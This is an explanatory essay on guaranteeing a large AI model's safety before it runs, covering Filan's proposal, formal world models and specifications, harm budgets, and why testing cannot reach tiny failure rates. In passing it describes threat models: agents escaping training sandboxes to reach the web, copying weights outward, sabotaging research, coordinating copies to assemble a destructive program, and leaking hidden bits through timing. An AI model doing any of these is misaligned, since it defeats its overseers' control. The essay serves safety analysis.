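# Guaranteeing that a large AI model is safe before running it

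## What it means to guarantee a model's safety before running it

Guaranteeing an AI model's safety before running it means using its numbers and code to show, before its first run that can affect the world, that it will not cause a catastrophe. Here, a certificate is a claim of this kind with evidence that someone other than its author can check. Some AI safety researchers want certificates because a sufficiently capable model might do irreversible harm the first time it acts, and watching and correcting it would then come too late. Nobody appears to have produced a certificate for a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time), although a person can produce one by hand for a network of a few numbers.

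The nearest existing practice is the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes preparing structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and incident investigation, which mostly concern the care people take around a model,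 whereas a certificate would have to follow from the model itself.

### Weights, forward passes and agents

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula. Its weights are the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and a forward pass is one computation of an output from one input. Some networks fit on a line:

y = relu(x) + relu(−x)

The function relu(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. The network has one input, x, and two hidden units, which are the intermediate steps between input and output. One unit multiplies x by 1 and the other by −1. Each then applies relu, and the network adds the results to get the absolute value of x. For example, a forward pass on x = 3 gives 3 + 0 = 3, and a forward pass on x = −2 gives 0 + 2 = 2.

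A language model is the same kind of object with far more weights. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. A forward pass then produces a score for every possible next token. A program outside the network converts the scores into probabilities, picks a token and adds it to the text. It then starts another forward pass, so a 500-token answer takes about 500 passes.

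An agent is this loop with one more program around it. When the model's text contains a request in an agreed format, such as to run some code or open a web page, that program carries it out, pastes the result into the text and lets the loop continue. The program doesn't change the weights, but it lets the model's output have effects beyond the text. A certificate therefore has to cover the deployed system: the weights plus everything that runs with them, including the inference code (the software that performs the forward passes), prompts, memory, tools, permissions and the number of copies.

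The absolute-value network has four weights, whereas a large model might have one trillion. A person reading one weight a second would take about 32,000 years to read them all. At 2 bytes each, the weights fill 2 terabytes, so a single copy needs at least 25 graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or perhaps 32 to leave room for intermediate results. A thousand copies running at once would occupy 32,000 GPUs. The way engineers divide each copy among its GPUs affects whether the certificate describes the system that actually runs.

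### Filan's proposal

In 2020, Daniel Filan, then a doctoral student working on the transparency of neural networks, wrote that he wanted developers to be able to examine a trained system and answer two questions: does it have the cognitive ability to cause human extinction, and might it try? They would answer "zero-shot", before deployment, so that the system had no chance to behave badly before anyone could detect and prevent it. Filan acknowledged that he had no plan for building a safe system and wanted the check to filter out unsafe ones. The idea is related to the "first critical try" in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. Filan assumed that training alone would not settle the questions, since developers cannot simulate every situation that a deployed system will meet. He also assumed that developers would run such a check if they could do so easily, and would hold back a system that failed.

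Showing firmly that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe would be enough to guarantee its safety. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that the cleanest argument that the models of the day would not cause a catastrophe was probably that they lacked the capability, and that developers would need new tools once they could no longer rule the capability out. After that point, a guarantee depends mainly on whether the model might try to cause a catastrophe, which is much harder to determine from a list of numbers.

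Filan wanted definitions to be structural, meaning that they refer only to facts that are easily accessible before the system runs. He rejected performance-based definitions because they refer to facts that become known once the system runs, when it may already pose a danger. He also rejected subjective definitions, which depend on an observer's beliefs or preferences.

The claim that the absolute-value network's output is never negative is structural. It follows from the formula, because relu never gives a negative number and the network only adds relu's outputs. The claim that its users have never had a bad result is performance-based, so it gives no assurance before anyone has used the network. Filan discusses a definition on which an agent is a system that you cannot usefully predict from its mechanics but can predict by assuming that it nearly optimises some objective. This definition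 is not structural, because it depends on who is doing the predicting and nobody can apply it until there is behaviour to predict.

A definition of danger can be technically structural and still useless. An example is "a system is dangerous if the nearest human, when asked, calls it dangerous", which gives the human no basis for answering. Filan's example of a better approach was temperature. Physics defines temperature through the relation between a system's energy and its entropy. He counts that definition as subjective, yet a thermometer gives the same number as the definition for almost every system. He hoped for something like a thermometer for agency, belief and preference, but admitted that nobody had one. He thought it unclear whether "optimisation" and "belief" had satisfactory computational definitions, and conceivable that no feasible computation could extract the needed information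 from a typical network. He pictured analysis tools that return "OK", "dangerous" or "don't know", but how often they would return "don't know" was an open question. A tool that returned "don't know" for every large model would make no errors, but it could not be used to certify any of them as safe.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that some zero-shot analysis is unavoidable, since there are no past examples of a system causing extinction to study. But he doubted that developers would ever understand a powerful network well enough for the filter to work. In 2020, he roughly estimated the costs for a network that classifies photographs. Training one cost about $50, while researchers had spent perhaps ten person-years working out how one of these networks worked. At $250,000 a year, that work comes to $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the cost of training. Shah said that counting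 the cost of collecting data might reduce this ratio by a factor of ten. Filan thought the early work was a poor guide to later costs because it had taught researchers what to look for.

The figures are old and the network was tiny by present standards, so the ratio does not apply to a current model, but the disagreement about growth still does. Shah expected the labour of understanding a network to grow faster than the network, because he did not expect large networks to divide into neat modules that people could study one by one. Filan answered that the cost of training also grows faster than the network. From published scaling trends he estimated, with some hesitation about the derivation, that training cost rises as the number of weights to the power 1.6. A network with 1,000 times the weights would then cost about 63,000 times as much to train, and the cost of understanding it could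 rise by as much without becoming a larger share of the total. Shah found the estimate reasonable, but it does not show that the cost of understanding would grow no faster than the cost of training.

### What counts as running

Shah also questioned what counts as "deployment". He pointed out that the system acts during most training, and that many interpretability techniques (methods for explaining what a network computes) work by feeding the network an input and looking at the output. He asked why none of this counts as running the system. His example was OpenAI Five, a system that played a video game. It trained mostly in simulation, then played against people of increasing skill, and finally played anyone who wanted to face it over the internet. Shah asked at what point in that sequence it was deployed.

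Filan counted a computation as running, in the relevant sense, if its outputs reach actuators that could plausibly cause a catastrophe. Actuators are the channels through which outputs act on the world, such as a computer screen watched by a human or the ability to send things over the internet. He imagined that a system in training would control no such actuators. In his view, interpretability techniques that compute outputs were "suspect, but could be fine" inside a suitable sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. For a system exposed to the world gradually, he wanted safety determined before the first exposure. He left the problem of how to tell when a network has access to dangerous actuators for someone else to solve.

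This is a good answer, and it means that "without running it" cannot have its literal sense. Training consists of forward passes, each batch followed by a small adjustment to the weights. At the instant after the last adjustment the final weights have, strictly, never run, but nearly identical predecessors have by then processed an enormous amount of text. The phrase can still mean at least three things:

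- **No forward pass.** The reviewer works from the weights and code alone and never computes the network's output on a particular input.
- **No outside effects.** The reviewer may run the network and use what happens as evidence, so long as the outputs stay inside a sealed computer.
- **No consequential run.** The certificate must exist before the first run whose outputs can affect the world outside the computer, through people, tools or networks. How the reviewer gathered the evidence is left open.

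A certificate is due before the model's first consequential run. Some methods for producing one also avoid forward passes entirely, but this should not be required of every method, because sealed runs are often informative and the model has already been through many forward passes in training.

Sealing a model off from the world is hard. Filan's list of actuators includes a screen watched by a human, so a researcher who reads a model's test transcripts opens a channel through which it can affect the world. A pass-or-fail score opens a much narrower channel. The seal can also fail completely, as when an OpenAI agent in training reached the web and an outside chatbot from an environment meant to have no internet access. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Training can therefore be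 a consequential run itself, contrary to what Filan imagined in 2020.

OpenAI now treats it as one. In August 2026 it described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, during which it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reported that, after a further pause, the company restarted frontier training on October 1 without internet access. The agents still have browsers and code environments but work on a stored copy of web material. This restores something close to the situation Filan had in mind, provided the agents are in fact contained, which needs separate evidence.

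The first consequential run usually comes well before the public sees the model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by the model-evaluation organisation METR, argues against treating public release as the deadline for guaranteeing safety. It notes that testing before release suits cars and children's toys, where the main risk falls on the customer. A company's own staff may misuse a powerful model before release, and an agent working inside the company might sabotage research or copy its weights to outside machines. Thieves might also take the weights, and they would run them with their own prompts and tools, in a deployed system that no certificate had covered.

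Company rules have moved in this direction. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and also during development for those with "Critical" capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. These reviews happen at about the right moments for a certificate, but they rely on a different kind of evidence, which can miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when employees began limited use of a model built for long tasks, they saw failures that the company's evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and then restored limited access. This is a sensible way to learn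 from recoverable failures, but Filan's proposal concerns failures that one cannot recover from.

Requiring a guarantee early creates another problem, because reinforcement learning changes the weights at every update and a certificate for one set of weights does not cover the next. If the model has live tools during training, the certificate would have to hold for every set of weights that training might produce. This is a strong reason to keep training sealed, since only the final weights would then need a certificate.

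### Reading a program instead of running it

Software engineers have long used static analysis to study programs without running them. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich, Logozzo and colleagues, 2019) describes static analysis tools as programs that examine the source code of other programs and try to draw conclusions from it. Simple examples from Google's own practice include finding a test that never runs, or a badly formed logging statement that would crash the program if executed. Testing checks individual runs, but Facebook explained when it released its analyser Infer that static analysis can check many paths through a program at once, and sometimes all of them.

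Testing the small network on x = −2, 0 and 3 confirms only those three outputs, but its formula gives the output for every x. If x is zero or more, the second term is zero and y = x; if x is negative, the first term is zero and y = −x. Suppose someone adds a third unit, relu(x − 1000). An input of 1,001 would then give 1,002 instead of 1,001. Tests with x up to 1,000 would miss the change, but anyone reading the formula would see the extra term immediately.

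Ordinary code can be analysed without running it, even when there is a lot of it. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) describes a tool that searches for security and privacy problems in more than 100 million lines of code, which change thousands of times a day. Facebook adds that the tool cannot find every issue, and that it works on the kinds of issue suited to static analysis. Such a tool is useful even if it finds only some faults, but a certificate has to support the claim that faults of a certain kind are absent or sufficiently improbable. An analyser with unknown gaps is not enough to support that claim.

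Static analysis is harder for neural networks than for ordinary software. People write source code in named functions so that other people can read it. The trillion-weight model's inference code is written this way too, but analysing it would mainly show that the program multiplies and adds many numbers. Whatever would make the model dangerous is in those numbers, the weights, which nobody wrote and which carry no labels. Static analysis of a network therefore has to draw conclusions from the weights as well as the code.

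A reviewer producing or judging a safety certificate first writes down the claim, including which outcomes it forbids and the maximum probability of catastrophe it tolerates, called the harm budget. The reviewer then finds out how much of the claim tests can support, and tries to prove the rest for every input or, where proof isn't possible, to estimate it from the weights. The reviewer must also allow for behaviour that can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights, and must show that the result applies to the program that actually runs on the GPUs. Someone then has to decide whether to run the model, quite possibly with parts of the certificate still missing.

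## Writing down the claim to be certified

A reviewer cannot certify the sentence "this model is safe". It leaves open what the model can reach, which harms count, how long the assurance lasts and how much risk is tolerable. A claim that settles these questions has the following form:

*For every world model W in a stated set, the probability that deployed system S brings about a forbidden outcome H within period T is at most ε.*

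The description of S has to be exact, including its tools and the maximum number of copies. An agent that can only run code on a sealed computer is a different system from an agent with the same weights and a bank account, so each needs its own certificate.

H might be "at least a million people die who would otherwise have lived". Without the last five words, a war or epidemic that S had no part in would count against S.

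T has to be finite, because even a small yearly risk approaches certainty over a long enough time. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year comes to about 1% over a century. The claim should also cover deaths caused by what S does during T, even if they occur after T ends. Otherwise, it would not cover an agent that installs a destructive program on the last day of T and sets it to act a month later.

ε is the harm budget, and W is a world model, meaning a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings. The claim refers to a set of world models because nobody can express every uncertainty as a single probability. Suppose an agent gets one in every 1,000 of its commands to a chemical plant wrong. An operator catches somewhere between 90% and 99.9% of the wrong ones, and there is no basis for a best guess within that range. The chance that a given command is wrong and gets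 through is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. Since the claim must hold for every W in the set, the reviewer has to use 1 in 10,000.

### World model, specification and verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed claims of this kind for AI systems in general. The approach has three components. The world model describes what follows from the system's outputs. The specification states precisely which outcomes or actions the system must avoid. The verifier checks whether the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

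The formal definition treats each component as a function. The AI system is a policy, which takes everything the system has observed and done so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. The world model takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification takes a policy and a world model and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and may return a range.

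The number in the claim above is the probability that S brings about H. Suppose ε is 1 in 10,000. A verifier supports the certificate if it proves that the probability is at most 1 in 20,000, but not if it can only prove that the probability is at most 3 in 10, even if the true probability is zero.

A claim about inputs and outputs alone, such as "the absolute-value network never gives a negative output", needs no world model. "Nobody dies" is a claim about outcomes, so it needs a world model that describes how outputs lead to deaths. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, they also require it to over-approximate, which means allowing for everything that can happen and possibly more.

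They also grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Component | Low grades | Middle grades | High grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data; 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: learned causal models, tested against human-made ones; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physics; 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world |
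| Specification (0–7) | 0: none; 1: human judges' intuitions; 2: ordinary language that another AI system interprets | 3: hand-written formal rules for limited properties; 4: formal logic that relies on neural networks to recognise human concepts; 5: AI-written parts that humans audit | 6: hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties; 7: everything that humans might want, in all contexts |
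| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no quantitative guarantee; 1–3: tests of increasing rigour | 4–5: automated searches for inputs that cause failure; 6–7: searches that would cover every input if they ran forever | 8: a search with known coverage after a finite time; 9: a sound bound; 10: a sound bound with a proof short enough for people to check |

A sound bound is a limit that the true value provably never exceeds, though it may be far from the true value. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They allow a single system to mix grades, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker model of its interactions with people. But a high grade in one component does not make up for a low grade in another, so a level 10 proof that relies on a level 1 simulator applies only to the simulator.

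Much of their paper concerns a verifier that checks each output before it takes effect. A certificate issued before the first consequential run can use the same components, but its verifier has the harder job of covering every output that S might produce during T.

### Three ways to specify harm

Suppose S can order DNA from a synthesis machine, and the reviewer fears that it could cause an epidemic. The reviewer could specify the harm by outcome ("nothing S does leads to an epidemic"), by action ("S orders only sequences on an approved list") or by disposition ("S does not aim to cause an epidemic").

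A specification that names the outcome forbids what people actually fear, however it comes about. But the verifier then needs a world model that connects a string of letters to illness in people. Dalrymple and colleagues note that advice from a chatbot poses the same difficulty, because whether the advice proves harmful can depend on many facts about the world.

Harm also needs a definition. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch one as a starting point, using a causal model, which is a set of equations for how some variables determine others. Each outcome gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is, and the model includes a default utility for what is normal in the setting. An action causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than the default and some alternative action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose an agent recommends a treatment that leaves a patient at 0.6, when another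 treatment would have given 0.9. The recommendation did no harm if the default is no treatment, at 0.4, but it did harm if the default is standard care, at 0.8. The result therefore depends on which default is chosen, though the choice is easy when the outcome is a million deaths.

Specifying which actions are allowed requires much less knowledge of the world. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the paper, prefers this approach for DNA synthesis. A biosafety board would list the safe sequences, and the machine would refuse everything else. Checking a sequence against the list requires no theory of disease. Such a guarantee can even hold for any model weights. *Containment Verification* (2026) describes software that represents the AI only by the action it emits at each step, with a machine-checked proof that the software keeps its rule for every possible action. The guarantee still depends on the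 assumption that events in the software's model correspond to real effects outside it.

An action rule does not rule out harm caused through permitted actions. An agent that cannot order a dangerous sequence might persuade a scientist to make it. "No unapproved orders" may go along with "no epidemic" in ordinary conditions, but that link may not hold when a capable system is looking for ways around the rule. Dalrymple and colleagues connect this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

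Specifying by disposition comes closest to Filan's question of whether the system might try to cause a catastrophe. If a reviewer could establish from the weights that a model lacked a certain aim, much of the evidence would still apply when the developer added a new tool, whereas an action rule would need rewriting. But nobody has the instrument for measuring aims that Filan hoped for. Dalrymple and colleagues consider the related rule that an AI must never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, and note that checking it requires a reliable way to extract the system's beliefs. A disposition rule also misses accidents, in which nobody aims at harm, and misuse, in which the harmful aim is the user's.

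A reviewer can combine these specifications. Suppose the probability that S makes an unapproved DNA order is at most ε₁, and the probability that S causes an epidemic without making such an order is at most ε₂. Then the probability that S causes an epidemic is at most ε₁ + ε₂. Proving the second bound still requires a world model, but that model can leave out the effects of unapproved sequences, which are probably the hardest part to model.

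### The same output in two settings

*AI safety is not a model property*, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published in AI Snake Oil in 2024, argues that it is mostly a mistake to drop S and W and look for a certificate that covers the weights alone. Its example is an email that tells the recipient a project deadline is urgent and asks them to click on a link. The email is ordinary office correspondence if the link leads to the project's files, and phishing if it leads to a page that steals passwords. The text can be identical in both cases, and the model that writes it has no access to the page, so it could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

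They make the same argument about biological weapons. Most questions a would-be attacker asks concern synthetic biology in general, so a model guaranteed never to help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They apply the argument mainly to misuse and think it is weaker for accidents and other failures.

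A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, points out that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes elsewhere. This is compatible with the phishing example, which is about what a safety claim has to mention. A developer may reduce a risk by changing the weights, but the reviewer still can't say how much risk is left without knowing where the outputs go.

Engineering practice also supports stating the setting in the claim. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, explain that safety engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers working on frontier models, by contrast, typically consider questions that go beyond any one application, such as whether a model can evade human control.

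Certificates are still possible despite the phishing example, because a claim can cover many settings by including them all in its set of world models. A network whose weights are all zero gives the same scores for every input and would be safe almost anywhere. For a capable model, a wider set makes the claim harder to prove, and a set that includes every malicious user with every tool probably makes it false. The phishing argument is also weaker for an agent that carries out a whole attack by itself. If the agent writes the email and builds the page, the malicious part is among its own outputs, and a reviewer could in principle find the source of that part in the weights.

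### The harm budget

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect society's own criteria for risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. No such deliberation has produced a figure for ε, so this section uses 1 in 10,000 a year as an illustration. That limit is not especially strict, since for a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it allows an expected loss of 800,000 lives a year. If ten developers each created this much risk, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,000 a year.

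Now suppose that the system completes 10 billion tasks a year. A thousand copies could manage this if each finished a task about every three seconds, which is feasible because one copy can work on many tasks at once. Dividing the budget equally among the tasks gives

(1 / 10,000) ÷ 10,000,000,000 = 1 / 100,000,000,000,000

so each task may carry a probability of catastrophe of at most 1 in 100 trillion. That is far too small to measure by running tasks and counting failures.

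The division relies on the union bound, the rule that the probability of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. Suppose we count the tasks that cause a catastrophe in each way the year could go. The count is at least 1 in any year with a catastrophe, so the probability of such a year cannot exceed the average count, which is the sum of the tasks' separate probabilities. The bound holds even if failures are correlated, because correlation changes how they cluster but not how many there are on average.

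When two tasks each fail 1% of the time, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99% if the failures are independent, 1% if they always happen together and 2% if they never happen together. The union bound gives an upper limit of 2%, which holds however the failures are related.

This is useful because copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that makes one fail will probably make the others fail too. In the extreme case, all 10 billion tasks fail together or none do. The risk for the year then equals the risk for a single task, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 per task would be enough. So the limit of 1 in 100 trillion, though always sufficient for failures that single tasks cause, may be far stricter than necessary. To relax it, the reviewer would need evidence about how failures cluster, which is hard to get before the system has run.

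The union bound does not help with a catastrophe that no single task causes. Suppose a thousand copies each write one fragment of a destructive program, and each fragment is harmless until another program joins them. A reviewer who examines each task separately finds that its probability of causing a catastrophe is zero, so the sum is also zero, yet the system causes the catastrophe. The copies might not need to exchange messages, since identical weights could lead them all to the same plan. A human user could get a similar effect by splitting a dangerous project into innocent requests. So the S in the claim has to be the whole fleet of copies, and the per-task probability is useful only for harms that one task can cause by itself.

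Errors in the world model also count against the budget. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple case in which a proof covers n steps and the world model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. If δ is one in a million and there are 1,000 steps, this lower bound is 99.9%. The remaining 0.1% is ten times the yearly budget, even though the proof contains no mistake.

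### Proofs about a model of the world

Andrew Dickson thinks the gap between model and world is too wide for guarantees to be worth much. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) answers his objections and several others. Ammann co-wrote the original paper but speaks only for herself here, and she claims only that the approach deserves serious investment.

Dickson's main objection is that a proof is about symbols, so any guarantee will apply to a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. His example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had a guarantee that its onboard software would run as designed, but nobody had a proof that it would land, or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer.

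Ammann agrees that the guarantees concern a model, but replies that the model can be true without being exact. A model that places a temperature below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature is 12 or 49. If the system is safe at every temperature below 50, nobody needs to know the exact temperature. This is called sound over-approximation. The model includes everything that might really happen, so a proof that covers the whole model also covers reality.

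Ammann's biological example shows how this might save work. Dickson holds that predicting how dangerous a virus is would require simulating an entire body at the molecular level. Ammann replies that only exact predictions, such as how often a particular patient will cough, need such a simulation. She says one could show that a virus cannot infect people by checking whether any pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells would let the virus in. Each check involves a patch of membrane only 100 nanometres in radius. She accepts that the test would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

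This is a good reply to the demand for a whole-body simulation, but it guarantees something narrower than safety. A virus that cannot enter human cells might still destroy a staple crop. The example also depends on a theory of how viruses enter cells. Reviewers of a general-purpose agent have no comparable theory of all the ways its outputs could lead to a million deaths.

One can also get soundness easily by assuming that anything might follow from any output. That model is certainly true, but it allows a probability of catastrophe of up to 1, so it can't produce a useful certificate. The difficulty is finding a model broad enough to be sound and narrow enough to be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop that produced the original paper, doubts that anyone can do this for safety properties that matter. In the discussion under Ammann's post, he calls the agenda "vaporware"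 and asks for a demonstration. He also complains that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but general AI to argue that it is important. Another participant thought "vaporware" unfair because the paper was less than a year old and several projects had funding.

Good predictions do not show that a model is sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that trained in simulation. Its designers approximated the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs, and she reports that this was good enough to beat most human players, although the approximation has no certified limit on its error. Yu (2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that predictive accuracy alone is not enough to infer safety, because errors can spread from a model's observations or memory into unsafe decisions. *Foundation World Models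 for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites research in which systems learn world models with measurable abstraction error, the gap between a simplified model and the environment it represents. However, these errors are measured in a particular environment, and a catastrophe might begin with something that environment did not include.

Dickson next objects that even with perfect laws of nature, a prediction needs detailed data about the present state of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of this in a footnote, where they note that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Ammann replies that complete data is essential only for a model that predicts a single future. A model can instead give a range for whatever nobody has measured, and the proof can cover the whole range. This answers the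 objection in principle, but the range must contain the true value, so the less is known, the wider it has to be. If nobody knows how many people will follow an agent's instructions, the range may have to run from none to all.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a more general reason to think people can build sufficiently accurate world models. The most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and they argue that if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, people can model it well enough. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an attacker needs to predict the world along only one route to success and can adjust the plan on the way, whereas the reviewer has to bound the probability of every route in advance. They also note that the rules of chess are simpler than a policy for playing it well, so a world model may be easier to write down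 than the system that acts in it.

Dickson also expects any guarantee to be short-lived. Ammann accepts that this may be true but does not think it is a serious problem, because a developer can run a system for a short period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves another period. Some control systems already use a version of this idea, called black-box simplex architecture. An advanced controller runs the system while a simpler, more conservative one stands by. The verifier only has to show that, over the next couple of steps, the system will stay in a state from which the simple controller can recover.

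Short periods make proofs easier, but the total risk allowed per year stays the same. With daily renewal, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year allows about 1 in 3.65 million a day. The method also depends on having a fallback. A simple controller might steady a power grid, but no fallback can make people forget a message they have read or retrieve weights that an agent has copied to another country. For a language agent, each daily certificate would have to show that the day's outputs have no irreversible effects, which is a large part of what the yearly certificate had to show.

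Ammann also narrows her defense by largely agreeing with Hatfield-Dodds that reasoning about a large model's weights is intractable. She answers that in guaranteed safe AI, the guarantees are about the formal world model, and the large AI system is something to contain. Her replies therefore help with W but offer little to a reviewer who has to show from the weights what S will do.

### The hard case of human psychology

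Human psychology is the hardest case for the replies. Ammann says the approach is meant for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to directly because they could model and exploit human psychology. A participant in the discussion asked her how anyone would produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or write a specification that forbids exploiting it.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people nondeterministically. The world model contains a set of ways each person might behave, without probabilities, and the verifier checks that the specification holds for every one. To guarantee soundness, the set would have to include everything a person could physically do after reading the system's output. Some readers have access to dangerous pathogens or weapons, so the worst case would be a catastrophe whatever the AI's weights are, and the verifier could never approve a system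 that talks to them. A smaller set would exclude some reactions, and the reviewer would need evidence that no message could produce them. Experiments with today's human or AI persuaders cannot provide that evidence for a system more persuasive than any of them.

Another participant proposed limiting how much information reaches people. The idea builds on Ammann's answer to the worry that an AI could hide messages in its solutions. If a verifier accepts an answer only when it is provably the only correct one, the AI can only choose whether to give that answer or decline. That choice conveys one bit, equivalent to a single yes or no. The over-approximation of psychology would then be the assumption that people are safe from any manipulation of fewer than N bits, and nobody could use the system more than N times.

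This assumption is at least definite, but the participant who proposed it acknowledged that nobody knows a good value for N. A thousand hostile bits in a minute might be more dangerous than a thousand over a year. The AI could also leak information through how long it takes to answer or how much energy it uses. And the limit would be tight enough to rule out ordinary conversation and most work that has more than one acceptable answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 17 bits, so a 500-token answer can carry more than 8,000.

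Ammann largely concedes this point when she describes the approach's scope. She considers the approach unpromising for chatbots because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. She also considers it less suitable for problems that depend on the actions of individual people, unless something like the law of large numbers makes their combined behaviour predictable. That exception may not hold for a widely used model. The law works when individual differences cancel out, but copies of the same model may push a million readers in the same direction.

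Her replies are much stronger for electrical grids and supply chains, where she thinks the approach fits best. But the model that needs a certificate usually talks to people. The reviewer then has to show that S hardly ever produces manipulative text, which makes part of the claim about the model instead of the world. The world model would only need to describe how people respond to ordinary text, a more familiar subject. Somebody would still have to define manipulative text, and the definition would have to work against a system that may understand persuasion better than they do.

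## How far testing can support the claim

Most of what developers know about a new model comes from tests, in which they run it on many inputs, preferably in a sealed environment, and count the failures. If they find none, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only under certain assumptions about the inputs and the model. Even if those assumptions hold, no feasible number of tests brings the limit down to the harm budget.

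### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that the model fails on any one task, and suppose that the tests are independent. The probability that it passes all n of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. To get an upper limit on p, find the value at which a perfect score would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

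p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a model passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, or 3 in 1,000 after 1,000 tests. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what one had reason to believe before testing. At 99% confidence, the limit rises to about 4.6/n.

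By the rule of three, a developer would need 300 trillion tests without a failure to show that a task's risk is within its share of the harm budget, which is 1 in 100 trillion. A thousand copies of the model, together doing 10 billion tasks a year, would need 30,000 years to run that many tests. Finishing in one year would require 30,000 times as many copies, running on 960 million GPUs. Someone would also have to judge all 300 trillion results correctly.

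If either all the tasks in a given year fail or none do, perhaps because all the copies react to the same event in the news, the looser limit of 1 in 10,000 per task is enough, and the rule requires 30,000 independent tests. All the tests in one year come out the same way, so together they count as one independent test. Testing would therefore take 30,000 years again, and this time extra GPUs wouldn't shorten it.

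A system that does fewer tasks needs fewer tests. At 1,000 tasks a year, the budget allows a risk of 1 in 10 million per task, and showing that the risk is that low takes 30 million tests without a failure. The thousand copies could run those in about a day, though the independence assumption would still have to hold.

### Flight software

Safety engineers faced the same arithmetic when computers began to fly aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing, so testers would wait on average about 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs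 and can be tested much faster than they operate, but it doesn't cover flight controllers, which take in ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from an observer's prior beliefs and updates them on the evidence. If an observer starts with no useful beliefs about a program and watches it run for a time t₀ without failure, the probability that it survives a further time t is

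t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. By this formula, a 99.99% chance of getting through the next year requires about 10,000 years of testing without a failure, which is a third of what the rule of three requires but still impractical.

An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence needs less testing. However, Littlewood and Strigini show that nearly all of the confidence would have to come from those reasons. If the goal is a median time to failure of a million hours and the test lasts 1,000 hours, the observer essentially has to believe in that figure before the test. For a language model, that belief would have to come from something other than watching it run, such as an analysis of its weights.

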